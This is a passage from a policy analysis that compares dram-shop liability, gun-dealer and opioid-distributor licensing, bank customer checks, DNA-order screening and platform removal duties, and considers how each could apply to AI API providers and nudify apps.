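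- In Washtenaw County, Michigan, undercover officers visited bars, and the police then told the bars that enforcement was under way. After a year, service to actors who pretended to be drunk had fallen by 14.8% compared with bars elsewhere. The share of arrested drunk drivers who named one of the targeted bars as the place of their last drink fell by 36.3%.
- In Washington State, a similar campaign coincided with an 82.6% rise in sales to such actors compared with other bars. Even so, monthly drink-driving arrests linked to the targeted bars fell by 31.2%.

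Rammohan and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient. Mosher replies that the Michigan study deserves much more weight, because the Washington study had a small sample, a weak design and many problems carrying out its campaign.

A later study, *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018), supports Mosher's more hopeful view of enforcement. It covers New Mexico, where a bar can have its alcohol licence suspended for a first violation. Among people who binged in bars and other licensed premises, the share who had eight or more drinks on such an occasion fell from 42.1% in 2004–2005 to 22.6% in 2007–2008. The share hardly changed among people who binged at home or in other unlicensed places.

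### What happens when a drunk customer orders

If fear of lawsuits had made bars careful, we would expect them to refuse obviously drunk customers. Researchers test this by sending in actors who stagger, slur their words and order a drink. Norton reports that when Robert Saltz and colleagues did this at 300 bars and restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area, only 21% refused. Servers refused 31% of the women and 8% of the men. Even among fine-dining restaurants, fewer than a third refused.

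Bars in Californian university towns did worse, with servers willing to serve the actors about 90% of the time. A randomised trial covered 303 bars and restaurants in 18 of these communities, some of which received the programme earlier than others. Owners and managers learned how their staff had responded to the actors, and staff could take free online refresher training. The trial found no evidence that the programme reduced sales.

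Authorities in some areas of Minnesota ask people involved in drink-related incidents where they had their last drink, to identify the bars that come up often. In *Does a place of last drink initiative affect the likelihood of alcohol sales*, Toomey, Mark and colleagues (2024) sent actors posing as drunk customers to 396 establishments. The actors were served at 99% of establishments in areas with the scheme and 97% in areas without it. Only seven establishments refused.

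The scheme may have failed because bars felt no pressure from it. Newswise's *Restaurants and bars overserve alcohol despite policy designed to deter them* reports that most of the responsible agencies did not regularly contact the bars, and that few of those in regular contact used penalties. When researchers interviewed 44 servers for *Does a Place of Last Drink (POLD) Initiative Affect Alcohol Serving Staff* (2024), none showed awareness of the scheme. The tests also took place during the pandemic, when bars were short of staff.

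These results are strong evidence that the ban on serving drunk customers fails in practice, but weaker evidence about liability. California largely abolished dram-shop liability for serving drunk adults in 1979, so the Californian tests mainly show what bars do when they have little fear of lawsuits. In *Sales to Apparently Intoxicated Customers in Three States*, Buller, Woodall and colleagues (2024) found that actors got a drink on 72% of visits in California, 50% in Washington and 48% in New Mexico. They suggest that established server training may explain the difference. But Washington and New Mexico also have liability without major limits, by ChangeLab Solutions' count, and that could explain the difference equally well. Minnesota has such liability too, yet almost every bar there served the actors.

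Bars can get much better at refusing to serve drunk customers. In Stockholm, which has run a prevention programme since the 1990s, the refusal rate rose from 5% in 1996 to 77% in 2016, according to *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises*.

### How deaths could fall while bars keep serving

A small change in service may be enough to produce a 6.4% fall in alcohol-related deaths. NHTSA's *Evaluation of Responsible Beverage Service to Reduce Impaired Driving* (2017) reports that many studies have found that about half of intoxicated drivers had their last drink at a licensed bar or restaurant. If half of alcohol-related deaths also follow drinking in these places, and liability affects only those deaths, they would have to fall by about 13% to produce the overall fall. If deaths fell in proportion to service, bars that used to serve 90 of every 100 drunk customers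 could achieve this by serving 78, and an actor posing as a drunk customer would still be served almost four times in five.

This arithmetic makes the two findings compatible, but it does not show that refusals rose. None of these studies sent actors into bars before and after a state changed its liability law. The closest evidence is a trade magazine's survey that Holder and colleagues analysed. In states with high liability, 50% of respondents reported refusing drunk customers more than once or twice a month, compared with 34% in states with low liability. Only 11.7% of the bars and restaurants approached replied, and those that did may have been unusually responsible.

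Bars may also keep customers from getting so drunk in the first place. In the same survey, 9% of respondents in high-liability states offered happy hours or similar price cuts, compared with 30% in low-liability states. The difference remained when the researchers left out Massachusetts, which bans happy hours. A test in which an actor arrives playing a drunk customer would not detect this change. The survey found no difference in staff training or in checks on customers' age.

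Sloan and colleagues have better data on what owners do, since 67% of the eligible bars took part. Owners rated how likely a lawsuit would be if they served drunk customers, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each extra point on the scale, bars were about 2 percentage points more likely to ban staff from drinking on the job, 4 percentage points more likely to check job applicants' references, and 5 percentage points more likely to give staff written serving instructions. Bars whose owners thought a lawsuit more likely also trained their staff more fully, which conflicts with the magazine's survey. The threat of a citation from the police or the state alcohol board had no such effect.

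Anxious owners might both expect lawsuits and take precautions, so Sloan and colleagues adjusted for how worried each owner was about unrelated penalties, such as citations for overcrowding. Most of the results held up. The main exception was help for drunk customers, such as taking their car keys or finding them a ride home. Its link with the threat of a lawsuit was already weak and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. There is therefore only poor evidence that safe rides home explain how liability could reduce deaths without reducing drinking.

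The way bartenders are paid could explain why some ignore their bar's written instructions. Liang, Sloan and Stout (2004), in *Precaution, compensation, and threats of sanction*, found that employees served less irresponsibly when the owner or manager thought a lawsuit was likely. But employees also earned more when they served in ways that could lead to drink-driving, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter them less when most of their pay comes from tips.

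The actors may also poorly represent the customers who matter most. A bartender may be more careful with someone who has been drinking there all evening and is holding car keys than with a stranger who wants one beer. In the Washington campaign, sales to actors rose while arrests fell, which suggests that the two don't always move together. None of these studies compared how the same bars treated actors and regulars.

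Another possibility is that liability worked in the 1980s and has since weakened. Newswise reports that bars in the Minnesota study served drunk customers much more often than bars did in the decades before the pandemic. But Toomey and colleagues note that actors playing drunk customers have been served more than 80% of the time in multiple studies over decades, so the practice was already widespread.

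The best-supported explanation is that liability led bars to sell fewer cheap drinks and set more rules for staff, and probably to refuse service somewhat more often. A modest fall in deaths during the 1980s and early 1990s seems likely to have been real, and the main evidence is the timing in Texas. There is much less reason to expect a 6% fall in a state that adopted capped liability today.

### Which features AI intermediaries share with bars

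Dram-shop liability is workable because drunkenness is visible, the server meets the customer, the injured person can often find out who served the last drink, and the bar is a local business that can buy insurance. AI intermediaries share these features to different degrees.

| Firm | Signs it can see | Contact with the wrongdoer | Can the victim identify it? | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
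| Bar | Slurred speech, staggering | Face to face | Often, from the driver or witnesses | Local and often insured |
| API provider | Requests and pictures | Usually only with the app operator | Rarely, if an app hides its supplier | Strong for large firms, uncertain for small ones |
| App store | App descriptions and advertising | Online accounts of users and operators | Usually, if the victim knows the app | Strong for Apple and Google |
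| Model host | Model files and their descriptions | Often just a download | Rarely, once people share copies | Varies |
| Cloud provider | Amount of computing | With the firm that rents the computers | Rarely | Strong for large firms |
| Payment firm | Seller and amount | Payment accounts | From payment records | Strong for large firms |

Among these intermediaries, an API provider's view of its customers is the most like a bartender's. A request to undress a woman in a photograph is as plain a warning sign as slurred speech, but a request to swap two faces is harder to judge because the picture does not show whether the people in it agreed. App stores and model hosts can recognise an app or a file openly advertised by its maker for creating nudes, but they can tell little about one with a neutral description. A "should have known" test therefore suits an API provider for some requests, but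 makes little sense for a cloud provider.

AI intermediaries do not meet their customers face to face, which makes it harder to know who they are but could make refusal easier. In a bar, the employee who decides whether to serve a customer may want a tip or have a manager who overrules refusals. An API provider can set its rules once, in software, and apply them to every request. Liability could therefore change API providers' behaviour more thoroughly than it changed bars' behaviour, but with a badly drawn rule, a provider would also turn away lawful customers everywhere at once.

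Compliance would also be easier to check for AI providers than for bars. Researchers needed trained actors and many evenings to test a few hundred bars, whereas reporters needed only a prompt to test whether chatbots would put a woman in a bikini. A regulator could send thousands of test requests to an API provider and publish the refusal rates. The Minnesota results suggest that such tests would need to be backed by penalties, or at least followed by some contact with the firms that failed.

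Dram-shop law would be much weaker if drivers could not say where they had been drinking. Victims of harm involving an AI app often learn the app's name but not who supplied its model, so the supplier is harder to identify than the last bar that served a driver. A similar duty on API providers would need a way to make app operators disclose their suppliers.

The wrongdoers also differ: a drunk driver is usually careless, with judgement impaired by the drink itself, while someone who uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudify app intends the result and may look for another supplier if the first one refuses. Rammohan and colleagues found no evidence on whether drinkers who cannot get served in bars move to less controlled places, so research on bars is little help in predicting how often AI users who are refused would go elsewhere.

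A bar is subject to the courts of the state where it operates, but an API provider may serve an app in one country that harms someone in another. Insurance for small providers would also be hard to price. Insurers struggled to price coverage for bars even though alcohol was a familiar hazard, and they would have a much shorter record of claims for AI. Early premiums would probably depend more on a provider's size than on how carefully it screens its customers.

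## Licences, customer checks and suspicious-activity reports

Licensing requires a firm to get permission before it trades. The firm can lose that permission for careless conduct, even if nobody has traced an injury to it. Dram-shop liability, by contrast, applies only after a drunk customer has hurt someone, and the victim must prove which bar served the customer.

American law on opioid painkillers is a good example. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, companies that distribute or dispense these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* describes what follows from registration:

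- **Entry:** a company applies to the DEA, which can refuse it.
- **Records:** a distributor sends the DEA detailed data on its opioid sales.
- **Inspection:** the DEA inspects suppliers and investigates complaints about them.
- **Loss of the right to trade:** the DEA can suspend a registration at once or begin proceedings to revoke it. It can also seek fines, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

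Licensing avoids some of the problems that make lawsuits difficult. A woman who does not know which company's model altered her photograph cannot sue that company, but a licensing agency could still inspect it. The threat of losing a licence also works on firms with few assets, because a firm that could never pay a large award still has future profits to lose. But every firm bears the cost of compliance, including those that would never have caused harm, and victims receive no compensation. The effectiveness of licensing also depends largely on whether the agency carries out inspections.

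### Gun dealers

Gun dealers in the United States need a federal licence, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives can inspect their records. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that the bureau audits only 12–40% of dealers in a five-year period. Most dealers the bureau finds breaking federal law keep their licences.

Yet one dealer's conduct can greatly affect how many new guns reach criminals. Until May 1999, one shop sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after sale. On May 9, a local newspaper reported that the shop led the country in "crime guns". The next day, the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured. The flow of new guns to criminals in the city then fell by 44%, measured by the guns police recovered within a year of sale. Recoveries of guns recently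 sold by the shop fell by 73%.

These figures can also be used to check for *displacement*, the move of harmful use to a supplier that takes less care. If the shop had supplied 50% to 60% of the new crime guns, a 73% fall in its own sales to criminals would reduce the total by 37% to 44%. The actual fall was at the top of that range, so other shops do not seem to have taken over its criminal customers. Some of those customers may have turned to older or stolen guns, which this measure does not count.

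The Milwaukee shop changed its practice voluntarily. *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster and colleagues, 2006) examines cases where the authorities applied pressure. Police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary ran stings against dealers they suspected of helping with illegal sales, and the dealers also faced lawsuits. In Chicago the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). Detroit had a gradual fall and Gary had no significant change. Comparison cities had no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit. Because the stings and lawsuits came together, nobody can say how much of the effect came from fear of losing a licence and how much from fear of damages.

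An agency with few inspectors that visits the gun dealers who account for the most crime guns will often end up at the largest shops, which may not be the most careless. According to an often-cited federal figure from 1998, 1.2% of dealers accounted for more than 57% of crime guns, but *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* points out that such figures ignore how many guns each dealer sells. In the Californian data, 10% of dealers accounted for 95% of crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker after adjusting for sales. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it ranked API providers by the number of complaints about them.

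### Opioid distributors

Opioid distributors have had an explicit prevention duty for decades. DEA (2019) rules require them to know their customers, which are mostly pharmacies, and to have a system for identifying and reporting suspicious orders. Orders are suspicious if, for example, they are unusually large or depart from the customer's normal pattern, and distributors must avoid filling them.

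For years, the DEA could not use the reports. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious orders, but that the DEA's database held reports from only eight. Most of the others sent their reports to local DEA offices, which never uploaded them. When the inspectors asked for these reports, the DEA could not find them. Its data on ordinary sales often took a year to complete. The DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020) proposed a rule under which every report would go to one central database. *Drug Control* (2020), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the DEA's systems still did not analyse the industry's sales data in real time.

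Some distributors reported almost no suspicious orders. Morris & Dickson, the fourth-largest distributor in the country, shipped 12,000 unusually large opioid orders between 2014 and 2018 and filed three reports. A DEA judge recommended in 2019 that the company lose its licence, but the DEA did not order this until May 2023, and the company kept shipping drugs in the meantime (Goodman and Mustian, 2023, *Drug distributor that failed to flag suspicious opioid orders gets license revoked*). Three larger distributors agreed to pay $21 billion over 18 years to settle opioid lawsuits, but only after the deaths that the licensing system should have helped prevent.

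A pharmacy can also get around a distributor's checks by buying from several distributors, so that no single order looks unusual. Medical Xpress (2024) reports a study of the years 2006 to 2014 in which a one-unit increase across three dimensions of supply-chain complexity was associated with 16% more opioid dispensing. This is a correlation, and busy pharmacies may simply need more suppliers. In 2019 the DEA began to let distributors see how many other distributors had supplied a prospective customer in the latest six months of data and how much they had sold, but not who they were. API providers have the same problem when a customer splits its requests among them.

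The best evidence on licensing comes from cases where the DEA did act. Donahoe examined 540 enforcement actions that shut down prescribers, pharmacies and distributors between 2006 and 2014. The analysis compares counties by when and how heavily enforcement reached them, and adjusts for anything that affected a whole state at the same time. The DEA tended to act near cities where it had staff, but death rates before enforcement did not predict where or when it acted.

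For every 100 pills that a closed pharmacy would have supplied, the county's total supply fell by 146, because other pharmacies cut back as well. For a distributor, the fall was only 38. Most pharmacies found another distributor, but those most like the pharmacies the DEA had closed generally could not, and their supply fell by 95 pills for every 100. Donahoe estimates that the 540 actions together reduced the national opioid supply by 4% and prevented 5,948 deaths from drug poisoning.

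In Donahoe's model, closing a supplier has little effect if all suppliers are equally careful, because its customers move to the others. If suppliers differ, the riskiest customers gather at the most lenient ones and have nowhere to go when those close. The operators of nudify apps may likewise gather at a few lenient API providers, in which case action against a few companies could have a considerable effect.

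They could also switch to an open-weight model, much as someone who loses access to pills might switch to heroin. Donahoe found no rise in heroin deaths, and the estimates rule out a rise larger than about half the fall in prescription opioid deaths. But earlier research on other restrictions, such as a change in the formula of the painkiller OxyContin, found that users switched to heroin. Downloading a model is also easier and safer than buying heroin, so switching could be more common with AI.

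Enforcement also made it harder for some patients to get medicine. In a national survey for GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2015), over half of distributors had set stricter limits on how much their customers could order, and 84% of these said DEA enforcement had influenced them to a great or moderate extent. Of 84 individual pharmacies, 52 said such limits had seriously or moderately restricted their ability to supply people with legitimate needs. Pharmacies lose sales when distributors set limits, so they had a reason to complain. DEA officials generally did not believe that enforcement had reduced access. But a distributor that caps order sizes will refuse some legitimate orders.

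### How a bank checks its customers

Banks have a similar duty on a far larger scale. In the United States it comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments, and it works in roughly this order:

1. **Identify the customer.** Before it opens an account, the bank collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verifies them. It asks companies who owns and controls them.
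2. **Record the purpose.** The bank asks what the account is for, so that it knows what to expect. A restaurant will deposit cash every week, but a retired teacher probably won't.
3. **Watch the transactions.** Software flags payments that do not fit, and employees review them.
4. **File a report.** If the bank suspects a crime, it sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It may not tell the customer. A safe harbour protects it from being sued over the report.
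5. **Decide whether to keep the customer.** The law usually leaves this to the bank, which may face awkward questions if it goes on serving someone it has reported several times.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. It also received about 20.8 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks must file even when nothing looks wrong.

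Law enforcement staff and banks give different pictures of how useful these reports are. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that a median of about 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Both findings can be true, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank and may need only a few reports out of millions.

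Neither figure measures whether money laundering has fallen. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. That estimate depends on guesses about criminals' income and omits crimes that people abandoned because they could not safely bank the proceeds. Still, after several decades, banks have much weaker evidence of how much crime their reports prevent than of how many reports they file.

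### Why heavy penalties can make reports less useful

Takáts (2011) argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* that large fines can cause banks to report too much. A bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and it passes on some of that knowledge when it reports one payment and not another. If the bank reports everything, the government can't tell which payments the bank found suspicious.

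A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments and sorts them by how suspicious they look.

| Type of payment | Number | Chance that each is laundering | Expected cases of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Slightly odd | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0.2% | 18 |

Let q be the chance that a payment is money laundering, r the cost of writing a report, and F the fine for each case the bank fails to report. Reporting saves the bank qF on average, so it reports whenever qF > r, or q > r/F. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $1,000, the bank reports only payments with more than a 10% chance of being laundering. Raising the fine tenfold divides that threshold by ten.

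Suppose also that the government can investigate only 100 reports and has to choose them at random.

| Fine per missed case | Reports filed | Cases of laundering among them | Cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 75 | 7.5 |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 93 | About 1 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports three times as many real cases as under the lowest, but investigators find almost none of them. Takáts found American evidence consistent with this theory, and proposed lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $900 with a fine of $10,000 would raise the threshold back to 10%, and the bank would again file 100 reports.

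Real investigators can search reports for a name or an account number instead of choosing them at random, so a report that looked worthless when the bank filed it may help years later. Excessive reporting is therefore most harmful when the government relies on reports to discover crimes it doesn't yet know about. Morris & Dickson reported too little, filing three reports for 12,000 large orders. A firm that expects no penalty has little reason to report anything, so a legislature has to set a penalty high enough to make firms report but not so high that they report too much.

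### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also protect itself by refusing customers who would be expensive to check. A money-transfer business that sends migrants' wages to Somalia may be lawful, but it handles a lot of cash and sends it to a country where banks struggle to verify recipients. The bank earns modest fees from the account and risks a large fine. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many such businesses, including Dahabshiil, a major channel for money to Somalia.

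The practice, known as *de-risking*, is common in some places. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) surveyed banks near the border between the United States and Mexico. Nearly 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering, because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. As in the earlier economic model, a firm that loses only a small fee by turning away an honest customer has little reason to be careful about whom it refuses.

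These customers have few ways to object. When a government agency revokes a licence, the company can contest the decision at a hearing, as Morris & Dickson did for years. But a bank can usually close an account without giving reasons, and may be unable to disclose a suspicious-activity report that influenced the decision. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, finds the same problem in other industries where American regulators make large companies police other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has pressed Facebook, Google and Amazon to monitor outside companies, including app developers. The large companies' main penalty is to stop doing business with an offender, which can ruin a company that depends on one platform. Van Loo thinks this approach could help regulators with few resources, but warns that a poorly designed system would create a large area of unaccountable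 power.

### Licences for AI developers and risky uses

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. Congress did not enact the proposal. Curl and Rozenshtein describe another version, in which cloud providers would need government approval before letting a customer train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They compare it to licensing in aerospace and nuclear energy, and call its status "speculative".

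Licences for the largest developers would be fairly easy to enforce, since there are few such companies and they need enormous data centres. But a licence required only above a certain threshold of computing power does little about a nudify app that runs on a small image model. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, other dangerous models could also fall below the threshold.

Licences for risky uses would cover the app itself, but its operator is unlikely to apply for one. The opioid system deals with this by making suppliers check that their customers are registered. In AI, a law could require operators of image-editing apps to register and forbid API providers to serve unregistered ones. The agency could then reach operators abroad, as long as they needed an API provider within its jurisdiction. But a hobbyist with a harmless photo filter would have to register in the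 same way as a large company, and the agency would have to inspect thousands of small apps. The DEA's record suggests that it would be better not to create such a register without the staff to use it.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them against legal standards before putting them on the market. The Act set August 2026 as the earliest date for this requirement to apply, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it further. The process resembles the entry stage of licensing, but providers can assess most of these systems themselves, without prior approval from a public authority.

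### Customer checks for cloud computing

The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to apply the bank model to cloud computing. The proposal was based on President Trump's 2021 executive order, which aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American computers anonymously, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

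Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place. In March 2026, more than two years after the proposal, Curl and Rozenshtein still described the status of customer checks for cloud providers as "in flux". They list a separate Commerce Department rule from September 2024 as only proposed. That rule would have required reports on the development of the most advanced models, including safety test results.

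The United States is well placed to impose customer checks because the largest cloud providers are based there. However, Curl and Rozenshtein warn that customers could move to providers in other countries, and that detailed monitoring might expose trade secrets such as training techniques. They also worry that officials could cut off computing access for companies the governing party dislikes.

A rule like the 2024 proposal would help only a little against the harms caused by nudify apps. The proposal concerned foreign customers, and its reporting duty covered the training of large models, whereas a nudify app can run an existing model on a few rented computers. Investigators might still be able to use the identity check to find out who had rented the computers.

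### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have an advantage over cloud providers because they can see from the order what the customer wants. They can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and ask for more information about the customer if it matches. Many large companies have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

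In a 2024 framework, the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen both orders and customers and report suspicious ones. The obligation fell on the buyers, so someone with private money could still buy from a company that did not screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

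Tests suggest that screening has been easy to evade. With the FBI's approval, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them (*Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2024).

Better software can help. For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software might not recognise them. Many designs got through at first, but after developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. These computer tests did not examine whether an employee would act on a warning. The 2024 test was closer to what a real buyer would experience, and a regulator could repeat it regularly, much as researchers send actors into bars.

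### What identity reveals about intended use

A customer's identity helps a seller judge the risk of misuse when few people have a good reason to want the product. If someone orders part of a dangerous virus, it matters a great deal whether they work at a virology laboratory. Far more people have a good reason to rent computers or edit photographs, so a seller can learn little from a customer's name and address about what the customer will do. The operator of a nudify app may have a registered company and a valid payment card, just like the operator of an app that puts users' faces into film scenes.

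Banks partly solve this by asking about a customer's purpose and comparing the answer with what the customer does. An API provider could do the same with an app operator. If an operator says its app retouches wedding photographs, but most requests ask the model to remove clothing, the provider has good grounds to act. The information comes from the requests, though, and the stated purpose mainly makes them easier to interpret. A cloud provider normally sees only how much computing a customer uses, so it has much less to compare.

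A dishonest buyer can also send someone else. Gun dealers have long faced *straw purchasers*, people with clean records who buy guns for those who could not pass a background check. An app that buys access to a model creates a similar gap in customer checks, even if its operator is honest about who they are. In the case of the colleague's photograph, the API provider could verify every detail about the operator and still know nothing about the man who uploaded the picture.

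An identity check is more useful after something has gone wrong. It makes a ban harder to evade with a new account, and it gives the police or the victim someone to pursue. If the app operator had to verify its users as well, the man could no longer count on anonymity, which might deter him without anyone having to guess his intentions. But everyone who wanted to retouch a wedding photograph would also have to give an app an identity document, and some of the people running these apps should not have it.

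## Platform duties of care and notice-and-removal rules

Customer checks do little for the colleague once the man has posted her altered photograph on a social media platform. At that point, the law can mainly limit how far the picture spreads. Lawmakers have tried notice-based duties, which apply once someone complains about a single item, and *systemic duties*, the usual form of a duty of care in platform law. Under a systemic duty, even if no one has complained, the firm must assess the risks of its service, take proportionate measures against them and keep records that a regulator or auditor can check.

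### One fake image under each duty

Suppose the man posts the picture at 9 a.m. on Monday and the colleague finds it at noon. Under a notice-based duty, she has to report it. For example, Playboy's instructions for such reports, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, require a signature, enough information to locate the picture, a good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and her contact details. If she sends all this by 1 p.m., a platform with a 48-hour limit has until 1 p.m. on Wednesday to remove the picture, which will have been online for 52 hours by then. If someone has copied it to another site, she has to find it there and report it again.

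Under a systemic duty, the platform's work starts months earlier. It has to write down how people could use the service to spread fake nudes and which features make this more likely, such as a built-in image generator, and then choose measures to reduce the risk. In May 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommended *hash matching*, in which software turns a harmful image into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads against a database of fingerprints. This cannot stop the man's first post, because no database contains a picture he has just made, but it can stop the second if the colleague or the platform has added the picture's fingerprint by then.

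If the picture gets through anyway, a regulator would have to establish whether the assessment was good enough and the measures reasonable, which can take a long time. A missed removal deadline is much easier to prove. The deadline is also more useful to the colleague, because a well-written risk assessment does not oblige anyone to take down her picture.

### Three laws in late 2026

The British and European laws combine the two kinds of duty, while the American one relies on notices.

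| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Online Safety Act 2023, amended in 2026 | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
| Duty for one item | Remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours | Act quickly on learning of illegal content, or risk liability | Remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours |
| Duty for systems | Risk assessment and proportionate measures | Risk assessment, mitigation and audit for the largest platforms | None |
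| Standalone image generators | Mostly outside, with new rules due in 2027 | A poor fit | Mostly outside |
| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | 6% of worldwide turnover | More than $50,000 per violation |

The UK's Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content with each other, if they have links to the UK. Its duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025, and those on age checks for pornography since July 2025 (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Ofcom publishes codes of practice that act as a safe harbour, so a firm that follows the recommended measures counts as complying. Australia may adopt a similar model. *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, 2026) examines a bill that includes risk assessments and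 a general duty of care.

The British Act originally had no fixed deadline for removing a reported picture. Parliament added one in April 2026 through the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, parts of which are not yet in force. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), written while the bill was before Parliament, the platform must also remove copies that are "substantially the same". It may leave the picture up if it considers that the picture is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the report does not come from the person shown or someone acting for them.

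Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes the penalties behind the new deadline. A firm commits a crime if it disobeys a formal Ofcom order to act on intimate images. Ministers can also appoint "trusted flaggers" to help platforms judge reports. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* adds that ministers must designate a registry to give internet services information about such images. That could spare the colleague having to report the same picture to each site.

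Whether the Act covers an AI product depends more on how the product works than on what it can do. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if its users interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. When someone posts an AI-made picture on a social media platform, the platform has the same duties as for any other picture. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* quotes Ofcom's view that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet "are not generally in scope".

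Ofcom could investigate X over Grok images on the platform, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on closing this gap (DCMS, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and ministers plan to put regulations to Parliament in 2027. Firms covered by the new rules would have to assess how likely their services are to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood.

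The consultation asks which services the rules should cover. According to Osborne Clarke, the power Parliament granted extends to any internet service capable, wholly or partly, of producing AI-generated content, which seems to include API providers. But if the regulations cover only the services that consumers use, the duty for a nudify app would fall on its operator, who may be anonymous and abroad, and the API provider that alters the picture would have no duty.

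**European Union.** The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Under the Act, a host is not liable for users' illegal content unless it knows of the content and fails to remove it, a rule that Chaudhry's *AI and digital governance* traces to the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000. A notice from the colleague could give the platform that knowledge. The Act does not set a fixed number of hours for removal. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks each year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit.

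The European Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025. The fine concerned researchers' access to data, misleading verification badges and a poor archive of advertisements, so it does not show whether the Act gets illegal pictures removed. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case on whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok.

Pinsent Masons' *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms* reports a ruling by the EU's highest court that narrows the hosts' protection. Under the ruling, a platform loses that protection if it uses an algorithm, in its own interest, to decide how and in what order users' content appears. If a feed promoted the colleague's picture, the platform might therefore be unable to use its ignorance of the picture as a defence. She would still need a legal ground for a claim, because losing a defence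 does not by itself make a firm liable.

These rules don't fit a standalone image generator well. The hosting rules cover information that users supply, but a generator makes much of the picture itself. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but that would help more with pictures it finds than with pictures it generates.

**United States.** The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a reporting system. The law covers both deepfakes and real photographs, and platforms must also remove copies of a reported image, as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces these rules and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invites people to complain to the agency when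 a platform misses the removal deadline.

The removal duty applies mainly to sites and apps that serve as a forum for users' content. A nudify app that returns a picture only to the person who ordered it hardly fits that description, although the Act also covers services whose regular business includes making such images available. An API provider fits the definition even less. The American law thus helps the colleague after the man posts the picture, but requires nothing of the companies that helped him make it.

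### Fines that nobody collects

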